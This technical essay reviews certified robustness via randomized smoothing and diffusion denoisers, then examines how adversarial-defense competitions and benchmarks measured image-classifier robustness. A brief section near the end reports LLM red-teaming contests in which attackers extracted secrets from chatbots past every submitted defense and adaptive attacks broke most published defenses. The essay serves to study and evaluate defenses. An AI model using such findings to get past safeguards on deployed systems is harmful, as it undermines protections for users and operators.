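Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every image within this distance of the original:

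R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

R is an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.28 at p = 0.9 and 2.33 at p = 0.99. If σ = 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat", then R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and "cat" still wins the vote after any change smaller than 0.64.

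The proof looks for the worst classifier that f could be. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ, but the two clouds overlap. Among all functions that label at least a share p of the first cloud "cat", Cohen and colleagues found the one that labels the smallest share of the second cloud "cat". It is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, and its share is

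Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least that share. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the "cat" vote from 90% to 75% at worst, and no perturbation shorter than 0.64 can lower it to 50%.

The bound covers every δ shorter than R, even one chosen by an adaptive attacker with exact gradients. But the attacker must not know the random draws in advance, because they could otherwise tailor the image to those draws.

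R is also the largest radius anyone can prove from p alone. For any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier that has the same p but changes its answer. A given network may well resist longer perturbations, but p isn't enough to prove it.

### How certain is the certificate?

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new copies to find a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, they put it into the formula. Otherwise they abstain. For any image, the chance of certifying too large a radius is at most 0.1%.

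*LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that even this risk is unacceptable where security is critical, and that lowering it takes many more copies. The formula suggests that the second claim is overstated. With 10,000 copies that all get the same label, the largest certifiable radius is 3.2σ at 99.9% confidence and 3.0σ at 99.9999%. Cutting the risk a thousandfold with the same number of copies therefore reduces the largest radius by about 6%, though sampling can never bring the risk to zero.

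The certificate rules out a wrong label inside the radius R, but an attacker can still make the system refuse to answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation slightly shorter than R could bring the vote close to even, so that a system using a limited number of copies often abstains.

### What the denoiser is for

The theorem holds for any classifier, but the radius is useful only if f labels very noisy images correctly, which ordinary classifiers can't do. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead put a denoiser D in front of an existing classifier and took the vote over f(D(x + noise)). The same proof applies because the denoiser and classifier together are also a classifier.

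They tested this on a standard ResNet-50 with σ = 0.25. Smoothing alone could certify the correct label at a radius of 0.5 for only 4% of ImageNet photographs, and adding a denoiser raised this to 33%. When they treated the ResNet-50 as a black box and trained the denoiser with a different network, the figure was still 31%. They also put denoisers in front of four commercial image-labelling services, including Clarifai, and certified more of the labels than without a denoiser. That test used only 100 photographs and 100 noisy copies of each, and having so few copies limits the certified radius to about 0.37.

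Salman and colleagues trained their denoiser in a way similar to the guided denoiser. They first trained it to restore pixels, then fine-tuned it so that the classifier would give the denoised image the same label it gave the clean one. The fine-tuned denoiser left strange artifacts in the images but produced better certificates. Similarly, the guided denoiser had helped the classifier while moving images further from the originals.

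The guided denoiser, however, had to remove noise that an attacker had chosen, and it failed when the attacker chose different noise. In denoised smoothing, the defender draws the noise, so its distribution is the same in training and in use, apart from the small shift δ that the proof already allows for. Salman and colleagues' denoiser doesn't have to remove the adversarial perturbation. If it works badly, f mislabels more of the noisy copies, p falls, and the certified radius shrinks, so a weak denoiser produces a low score instead of a misleadingly high one.

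### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a public diffusion model as the denoiser and a public classifier, and trained neither. A diffusion model expects an image scaled by √α plus noise of variance 1 − α, so they find the noise level at which

σ² = (1 − α) / α

with σ measured on the model's own pixel scale. They multiply the noisy copy by √α and run the model once to get its best estimate of the clean image.

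Running the diffusion model once worked better than running the full denoising process, which adds fresh noise at every step. The full process produced sharper images, but it tended to add details that changed what the image showed. Carlini and colleagues also trained several denoisers on CIFAR-10 to find out why diffusion models do so well. At σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly classified 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% of images cleaned by one trained on the full range of noise levels.

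The results cover 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each certified using 10,000 noisy copies. Each entry in the table is the share of photographs that the system labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the column heading.

| Noise level | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
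| σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur because the certified radius cannot exceed 3.2σ, however reliably the system labels a photograph. At σ = 0.25, that limit is 0.8.

The 71.1% was 14 points above the best earlier result at radius 0.5. Some of that gain came from a better classifier, trained on many more images than ImageNet contains. On CIFAR-10, the same diffusion model certified 63.0% at radius 0.5 with a classifier trained on extra data and 55.7% with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone. But at radius 3.0 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues' 13.1% was well below the 23.4% of the best earlier method, whose classifiers were trained for smoothing.

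### Results since 2025

The denoiser's mistakes are one reason for the weakness at large radii. When the diffusion model misjudges the noise, the classifier receives a picture slightly unlike those it trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* by fine-tuning the classifier. They drew random noise, adjusted it by a gradient step to make the denoised picture harder to classify, and trained the classifier on the result. This adversarial training improves only the classifier, and the guarantee still comes from the vote.

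The table compares the best certified accuracies on ImageNet, with σ in brackets. The second column shows the most that every pixel value can change at once within each radius.

| Radius | Same change to every value | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 49% (0.25) | 71.1% (0.25) | 74% (0.5) |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 37% (0.5) | 54.3% (0.5) | 64% (0.5) |
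| 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 19% (0.5) | 29.5% (1.0) | 40% (1.0) |
| 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 12% (1.0) | 13.1% (1.0) | 29% (1.0) |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet photographs, so their figures have a standard error of four to five points. Their lead at radius 0.5 could be due to chance, but their lead at radius 3.0 is probably real. They report only 62% for Carlini and colleagues' method at radius 0.5, partly because they did not test it at σ = 0.25, where it does best.

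Using one noise level for every image forces a choice between small and large radii, which other recent work tries to avoid. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) starts from Carlini and colleagues' system, lets the noise level vary, and reports strong results across radii for a modest increase in computation. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues certify a diffusion model that denoises in many steps. They treat each step as a separate noisy release of information about the image and add up what an attacker could gain from all of them. They report better certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet.

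### Clean accuracy and computation

The certificate lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. Carlini and colleagues' classifier is 88.6% accurate by itself, but 82.8% accurate with noise at σ = 0.25 and 60.0% at σ = 1.0. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 fell from 67% to 44% over the same range. The guided denoiser lowered clean accuracy by only half a percentage point.

Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet photograph with a ResNet-50. Labelling a photograph without certifying it takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1%.

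A large diffusion model makes each copy slower to process. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image for one pass through the denoiser and classifier, in batches of 32. Certifying one photograph with 10,000 copies would take about four hours if that is the time for each copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a whole batch.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification and higher certified accuracy. It replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image. The paper describes its certificates as statistically sound, but they may depend on how accurate that approximation is, whereas Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the network. *LipNeXt* avoids sampling by building networks that limit how fast the output can change as the input changes,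 so its guarantee does not involve chance.

### How small is the certified radius?

The radii above look generous beside budgets such as 4/255, which is 0.016 on the 0-to-1 scale, but an L2 radius limits the total change to the image, not the change to each value. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255, the L2 length of the change is

(4/255) × √150,528 = 0.0157 × 388 = 6.1

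The radius of 0.64 in the earlier example is about a tenth of that. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value changes by only 0.64/388, or about 0.4/255. An ordinary image file can't store such a change, because its smallest step is 1/255.

Even if the system labelled all 10,000 copies correctly, certifying a radius of 6.1 would need σ of at least 1.9, nearly twice the full range of pixel values. The best ImageNet results stop well short of that radius. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 29% accuracy at radius 3.0, which corresponds to almost 2/255, the budget at which Uesato and colleagues reduced the guided denoiser's accuracy to 0%. So smoothing guarantees some accuracy where the guided denoiser had none, but it can't yet guarantee any at the 4/255 that researchers usually test on ImageNet.

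The comparison is a little unfair to smoothing, because an L2 radius also covers attacks that an L∞ budget excludes. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can change one pixel by 255, or 100 pixels by 25, within a radius of 1.0.

They also argue that larger images can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. This would allow a larger σ and a larger certified radius. But doubling an image's width and height also doubles the L2 length of a change of the same size to every pixel, so even if the tolerable σ doubled too, the certified change per pixel would stay the same.

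Other kinds of noise probably won't help much either. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that any noise distribution that can certify an L∞ budget ε for all classifiers must have a variance that grows at least in proportion to d · ε² on 99% of the pixels, where d is the number of values in the image. The standard deviation therefore grows at least in proportion to √d, the same factor that turned 4/255 into 6.1, and for large images the noise eventually obscures the picture. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) similarly concludes that Gaussian noise is close to the best choice for large images. Blum and colleagues' result applies to certificates that must hold for every classifier, so a better L∞ certificate would have to use some knowledge of the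 particular network besides its votes.

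## What can a competition show about a defense?

Nobody can yet certify a purifier at the budgets that researchers usually test on ImageNet, so they can only find out whether one works there by attacking it. Kurakin and colleagues argued that a defense's designers shouldn't do this alone, because a defense that survives their attacks may be robust, or they may have missed the right attack. It is also hard to tell whether a new attack succeeds because it is strong or because the researcher testing it set up the defense badly. In a competition, independent teams build the attacks and the defenses, and every team wants to win, so none has a reason to submit a weak one.

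The 2017 contest supports this argument. The guided denoiser kept 72.2% accuracy at 16/255 on black-box images that Liao and colleagues made themselves, and 59.4% under a stronger attack in their supplement. In the contest, one submitted attack reduced the winning entry, a larger system with four denoisers and four classifiers, to 11.8%, although most images probably had smaller budgets. The organizers published that worst-case score even though it didn't affect the ranking, so anyone who read the results table could see this weakness.

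The contest also tested 107 defenses on the same photographs, which no team had seen, and it led to better attacks. The best untargeted attack fooled the defenses more than twice as often as the organizers' one-step sample attack. The transfer attacks that defeated the Tsinghua team's denoisers in 2019 built on the momentum method from the team's own attack entry.

Still, first place went to a defense whose published version Athalye and Carlini reduced to 0% accuracy six months after the deadline. Several of the contest's design choices allowed such a defense to win, and later contests changed most of them.

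### The one defense that attackers could see

In the 2017 contest, attackers could not inspect the defenses or send them trial images, except for the organizers' best baseline, an Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes how that baseline fared. Kurakin and Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, also helped organize the contest.

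In the first development round, in August 2017, Tramèr and colleagues' network came first among 70 defenses with an average score of 95.3%, more than five points ahead of the next. It labelled 97.9% of the unaltered photographs correctly, so the attacks lowered its score by only 2.6 points on average. Attackers didn't have the network's weights in that round. Tramèr and colleagues then released them, and contestants could compute attacks on the network directly. In the final it averaged 77.3%, and under the worst attack it labelled only 93 of 5,000 images correctly.

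The Tsinghua entry won the final with the same average, 95.3%. Evidently, a defense can score that well against attackers who can't see it and still misclassify almost every image once they can see it.

Apart from the release, the two rounds differed in their attacks, which improved between August and October, and in their photographs. Two other entries in the final allow a cleaner comparison because they used the same released network and faced the same attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that Rafael Moraes's entry, which had the best worst-case score of all, randomly perturbed each image before passing it to their network.

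| Entry | Step before the network | Weights public? | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, first round | None | No | 95.3% | — |
| Baseline, final | None | Yes | 77.3% | 1.9% |
| iyswim, final | Random resizing and padding | Yes | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes, final | Random perturbation | Yes | 87.2% | 53.6% |

A small random step that the attackers didn't know about raised the worst-case score from 1.9% to 25.2% in one case and 53.6% in the other. Some of this gain may be real protection, because random changes can disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. But attackers who know about a random step can average over it, as two groups did when they broke random resizing. So much of the gain in the contest probably came from the attackers' ignorance of the step, and they didn't know about the winning denoisers either.

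Tramèr and colleagues also proved a bound on the error that a network trained by their method makes on a future black-box attack. The bound holds if the network resists a fixed set of transferred attacks and the new attack is not "much stronger", on average, than those in the set. Defenders can't guarantee the second condition, because they don't control what attackers invent. A contest score has a similar limit. It is a fair predictor of how the defense would do against another entrant working under the same rules, but a poor predictor of how it would do against someone trying to beat that defense in particular.

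A 2017 contest that fixed this by giving attackers full access to each defense might have produced no ranking, because every entry could have scored near zero. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that attempts to extend white-box robustness to ImageNet had failed, and their own network did not withstand multi-step white-box attacks. They called black-box security a reasonable and more tractable goal. Near-zero scores would have been more accurate, but they would have given teams little reason to enter.

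### Adding up the attacks

The 2017 rules gave every attack equal weight, and many of the attacks were weak. A defense's average score therefore measures how well it does against a randomly chosen contestant, but real attackers don't choose their methods at random.

The next year's contest, the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD 2018), scored defenses differently. According to *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), which describes the method behind the winning defense, the organizers used an "all-or-nothing" rule:

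all(d) = 1/N · Σₖ minₐ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

As before, d is the defense, Iₖ is the k-th image, yₖ is its label, and a is an attack. The minimum is now inside the sum, so an image counts only if the defense correctly labels every attacked version of it.

Suppose three attacks each fool a defense on 30 of 100 images, and no two of them succeed on the same image. Each attack alone leaves 70 images correctly classified, so the average and worst-case scores are both 70%. Only 10 images survive all three attacks, so the all-or-nothing score is 10%. All-or-nothing scoring is closer to the definition of robust accuracy because it in effect lets the attacker choose the best attack for each image, while worst-case scoring allows one choice for the whole set.

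The team that won in 2018 applied the new rule to the 2017 winner, using the five best attacks from the 2017 contest. The 2017 winner scored 0.04%, and still only 13.4% when the team left out two of the attacks. The team's own adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 43.1% against all five. In the 2018 contest, the first-place entry scored 50.6% against 48 attacks from other contestants.

The 0.04% is lower than the 2017 score partly because the rule is stricter. A larger limit on perturbations may also have contributed. *CAAD 2018* (2018), an account by entrants, gives the new limit as 32/255, twice the largest change that the 2017 denoisers were trained on. But the ResNet-152 faced the same attacks under the same rule, and the gap between 43.1% and 0.04% is too wide to be explained by the test.

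The 2018 winner also removed noise, but inside the classifier's layers, and its designers trained the whole network on attacks computed against it. A network without the denoising layers reached 43.1%, so adversarial training probably produced most of the improvement.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, an extra attack can lower a defense's score but never raise it, so a defense tested against 48 attacks can't be compared directly with one tested against five. The attackers still worked without seeing the defenses, so the winner's 50.6% is an upper bound that a white-box attack might lower considerably.

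### Time limits

The 2017 time limit, 500 seconds for 100 images, ruled out some stronger methods. The winning untargeted attack took ten steps and computed gradients on eight networks at each step, or 80 gradients per image, which took 423 seconds for a typical batch. The 2019 attack with Nesterov steps and faint copies, which fooled the denoiser entry on 96.1% of images, computes five gradients on each of four networks at every step, or 200 per image over ten steps. At the speed of the 2017 winner, a batch would take more than 1,000 seconds, twice the limit, so a 2017 entrant would have had to weaken the attack to use it.

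CAAD 2018 tightened this constraint, giving programs 1,000 seconds to process 1,000 images on a specified graphics processor, a fifth of the earlier time per image. The entrants wrote that the limits on time and perturbation size certainly influenced the design of their programs. A short limit favours attacks that do most of their computation in advance, such as the one-pass network that Preferred Networks entered in 2017.

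Organizers can remove the limit by letting attackers work on their own machines and submit finished images. But the attackers then need the original photographs beforehand, so the organizers can't test attacks on unseen photographs.

### Letting the attackers respond

In the 2017 competition, attackers and defenders had the same final deadline, so no attacker could study a rival's final defense and write an attack for it. An attacker outside a competition usually can, because a defense in use stays the same until its owner changes it.

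The organizers of another 2018 contest, at the NeurIPS conference, tried to fix this by letting attacks adapt to the defenses and defenses improve in response, repeatedly. Their paper, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), argues that a model may seem robust only because the attacks tried on it fail, and that most attacks fail for trivial reasons such as masked gradients. According to *Guessing Smart* (2018), by a team that came second in the targeted attack track, the organizers kept testing each attack against the current top five models, and each model against the current top five attacks.

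The attackers could also query the models, which returned only a label, with no probabilities or gradients. Attacks that use labels alone are called decision-based, and hiding the gradient does not protect a defense against them. These attacks typically start from an image the model already misclassifies and move it step by step towards the original image, checking at each step that the label stays wrong.

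The contest scored models by the size of the change needed to fool them instead of by accuracy at a fixed budget. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which describes the winning defense, a model's score was the L2 distance of the smallest change that made it fail under the five best untargeted attacks, averaged over the images. This avoids the arbitrary choice of a budget. A model that withstands changes of 4/255 but fails at 5/255 gets a perfect score in a test at 4/255 and zero in a test at 5/255, while distance scoring credits it for the amount of change it withstands. Distance scoring also gives a low score to a defense that withstands large perturbations of a familiar kind but fails against a tiny unfamiliar one.

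The winning team trained ResNet models with a form of adversarial training that also penalises the network for changing its answer close to a training image. Its average distance was 11.41% larger than the runner-up's, in a contest with about 2,000 submissions. *Guessing Smart* reports that more than 60 teams took part and that most of the winning models used variants of ensemble adversarial training, while denoisers were "notably absent". This information came from private correspondence, and it doesn't show whether denoisers entered and lost or nobody tried them. By then two groups had published white-box breaks of the guided denoiser, which may have discouraged teams from using denoisers.

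The format still didn't give attackers full knowledge of the defenses. An attacker who sees only labels needs many queries for each image, and a defense whose answers vary randomly can disrupt those queries without being more robust. The images were also easier to handle than those in the 2017 contest, because this one used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) goes further by proposing a contest in which attackers may submit any picture, as long as people agree on what it shows. The task is simply to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers can submit pictures against a team's defense at any time. Every Friday night the organizers collect the week's pictures, publish them, and ask human judges to confirm that each one clearly shows a bird or a bicycle. The defenders can appeal. The first team to break a defense wins a small prize, and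 a defender wins a prize only if the defense stays unbroken for months.

Under these rules, a single valid picture is enough to defeat a defense, however well the defense does on average. Attackers have no limit on computing time, and they act after the defender has committed to a defense. However, human judging makes the process slow, and the organizers limited each team to ten attacks a day. A successful defense would also mean less than one on ImageNet, because the task has only two classes instead of a thousand.

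### What two of the organizers advised later

Kurakin and Goodfellow later co-wrote a guide to testing defenses with Carlini and others, last revised in February 2019. Several of its principles conflict with the format of the 2017 contest.

Most importantly, robustness is a negative goal, meaning that defenders have to show that no attack works. Evaluators should therefore start by working out which attacks might defeat the particular defense, then try them as hard as possible. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because researchers tuned those settings against older defenses. Nearly every attack in the 2017 contest was likewise not tailored to the denoisers, because its designers had tuned it against public networks and, between rounds, using the scores of the whole field.

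Carlini and colleagues also compare adversarial testing with random testing. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately. An average over many attack programs falls between the two, because each program searches for failures but none targets the particular weaknesses of the system being tested.

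As a third principle, Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some information secret, as in cryptography, where the method is public and the key is not. The secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and attackers should be unable to extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers meet both conditions as long as their distribution is public.

A denoiser's weights don't meet the first condition well. The owner can train a new denoiser, but denoisers trained by the same recipe probably make similar corrections, so an attack on the leaked version would likely work on its replacement. The 2017 contest kept both the weights and the method secret, but Carlini and colleagues say defenders can't expect to keep the method secret.

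To test a defense fairly, researchers should attack it within the threat model it claims, meaning the attacker's stated goals, knowledge and abilities. An attack that needs a change of 32/255 doesn't refute a claim of robustness to changes of up to 16/255, and a white-box attack doesn't refute a claim about attackers who can't see the system. Stating the threat model also makes a claim falsifiable, because it defines which experiments would contradict it.

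The contest's rules fixed the perturbation budget, the attackers' knowledge and the computing time, so its result has a precise meaning. The Tsinghua entry labelled 95.3% of the images correctly, on average, under 145 attacks that teams wrote without seeing it. Nothing found since contradicts that result, but successful white-box attacks contradict the broader claim in the team's paper that the denoiser also improves robustness when the attacker has full access.

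### Publishing the defenses

In 2021 the Tsinghua group organized a contest with public defenses, and three members of the 2017 winning team, Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang and Jun Zhu, were among the organizers. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* that incomplete or incorrect evaluation was holding back work on robust models. They ran the contest with Alibaba's security group alongside a workshop at the CVPR conference. Su (2021), in *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K*, announced total prizes of $100,000 for this contest and a second one on unrestricted attacks.

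*CVPR Competition 6 Summary*, a contestant's account by c0ldstudy, describes a contest in which only attackers competed. In the first stage, the organizers gave everyone 15 defended models, all based on adversarial training, and asked for one general attack with the highest possible success rate. In the second stage, they added hidden models to penalize attacks fitted too closely to the first 15. The attacks ran on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

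One entry later appeared as a paper, *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022). It compares the entrants' attack, A³, with AutoAttack and other older attacks on published defenses. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of five adversarially trained networks under each attack.

| Defense and network | No attack | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack | A³ |
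|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULAT, WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 66.75% | 65.88% | 65.78% |
| Fixing Data, WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 65.10% | 64.25% | 64.19% |
| ULAT, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.48% | 63.63% | 62.80% | 62.70% |
| Fixing Data, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% | 61.64% | 60.75% | 60.66% |
| RLPE, WideResNet-34-15 | 86.53% | 61.25% | 60.41% | 60.31% |

The new attack lowered AutoAttack's figures by at most 0.10 points, and even plain projected gradient descent came within a point of it. The entrants' main gain was speed, since their attack needed about 11 times fewer forward passes and six times fewer backward passes through the network.

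Agreement among different attacks doesn't prove robustness, because they can all miss the same weakness. But these networks' scores barely changed even though their weights were public, their gradients were usable, and contestants could gain money and reputation from a large drop. The guided denoiser's score, by contrast, fell from 75% to 0% when a better attack replaced the designers' attack.

The 2021 format has a gap too, because the organizers chose defenses of a type that had already survived years of attack. The contest could refine those defenses' scores but was unlikely to expose a weak idea. It also rewarded a single attack that works on many networks, while new purifiers have usually been broken by attacks written for one specific defense.

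### A contest without a closing date

*RobustBench*, the standing benchmark, works like a competition with no end date. It ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and offers their weights for download, so anyone can try to lower a score. AutoAttack combines three gradient-based attacks with one that only queries the network, and its settings are fixed, so designers can't weaken it by choosing poor ones. This deals with most of what went wrong in 2017, because the attacker has full access, an image counts toward accuracy only if it survives all four attacks, and the defense stays open to attack after publication.

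The benchmark suits purifiers less well because it excludes defenses that behave randomly, have no usable gradient, or run an optimization loop on each image. Random resizing, image quilting, Defense-GAN and the diffusion purifiers all fall under at least one of these exclusions. The guided denoiser gives the same output every time and has an ordinary gradient, so the benchmark could have tested it, and AutoAttack would almost certainly have reduced its accuracy to 0%.

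The exclusions make sense, because AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of randomized purifiers, as it did with DiffPure. But they leave new purifiers without a neutral ranking. Each group tests its own design with attacks it picks, which is the arrangement the 2017 organizers set out to replace. Corrections have come from outside researchers who were willing to spend days of computing time on a single purifier.

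### Language models

Recent contests on defenses for language models have been designed to let attackers go second. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe one in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. Teams first submitted defenses meant to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret, and other teams then tried to extract the secrets. The attackers got past every defense at least once. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) similarly found that attackers who adapted to each of twelve published defenses got past most of them with high success rates.

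Unlike the 2017 contestants, these attackers had a fixed target that they could probe repeatedly. "At least once" is also a strict standard. It shows that no defense was perfect, but it doesn't distinguish a defense that failed on the first try from one that failed after thousands.

### How others cite the 2017 win

Few readers look up a contest's rules, so their understanding of the win depends on how later authors describe it. The organizers, Kurakin and colleagues, were careful to say in their report that cleaning the input fails when the attacker knows about the defense, and they credited the winning denoisers only with being effective in the black-box case.

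The designers of the 2018 vision challenge were less careful about the 2017 contest as a whole, writing that it had demonstrated that ensemble adversarial training can effectively defend against current transfer attacks. The contest had tested only the attacks that existed in 2017. Within a year of that statement, Dong and colleagues at Tsinghua published transfer attacks that fooled one of the contest's ensemble-adversarially trained networks, the Inception-ResNet v2, on 78% of images.

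Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that the guided denoiser makes a classifier more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks, and that it won the 2017 contest "by a significant margin". They don't mention the 0% results, and none of their 152 references is a paper that broke the denoiser.

Their table of defenses gives the denoiser's best performance as 72.2% on ImageNet. This matches the figure in Liao and colleagues' paper for black-box attacks at 16/255, but the table omits the budget and the kind of attacker. It also lists projected gradient descent among the attacks that the denoiser covers, although both groups used that attack to reduce the denoiser's accuracy to 0%.

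One survey can't establish how common this is, and the same survey does better in its passage on ensemble adversarial training, which notes that later black-box attacks lowered the accuracy of networks trained this way. A reference to the right paper would not always have helped, either. The survey cites Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper on evaluating robustness as the source of an attack. A main result of that paper was that the attack defeats defensive distillation, an early defense that the survey's table still lists with a best performance of 95.8%.
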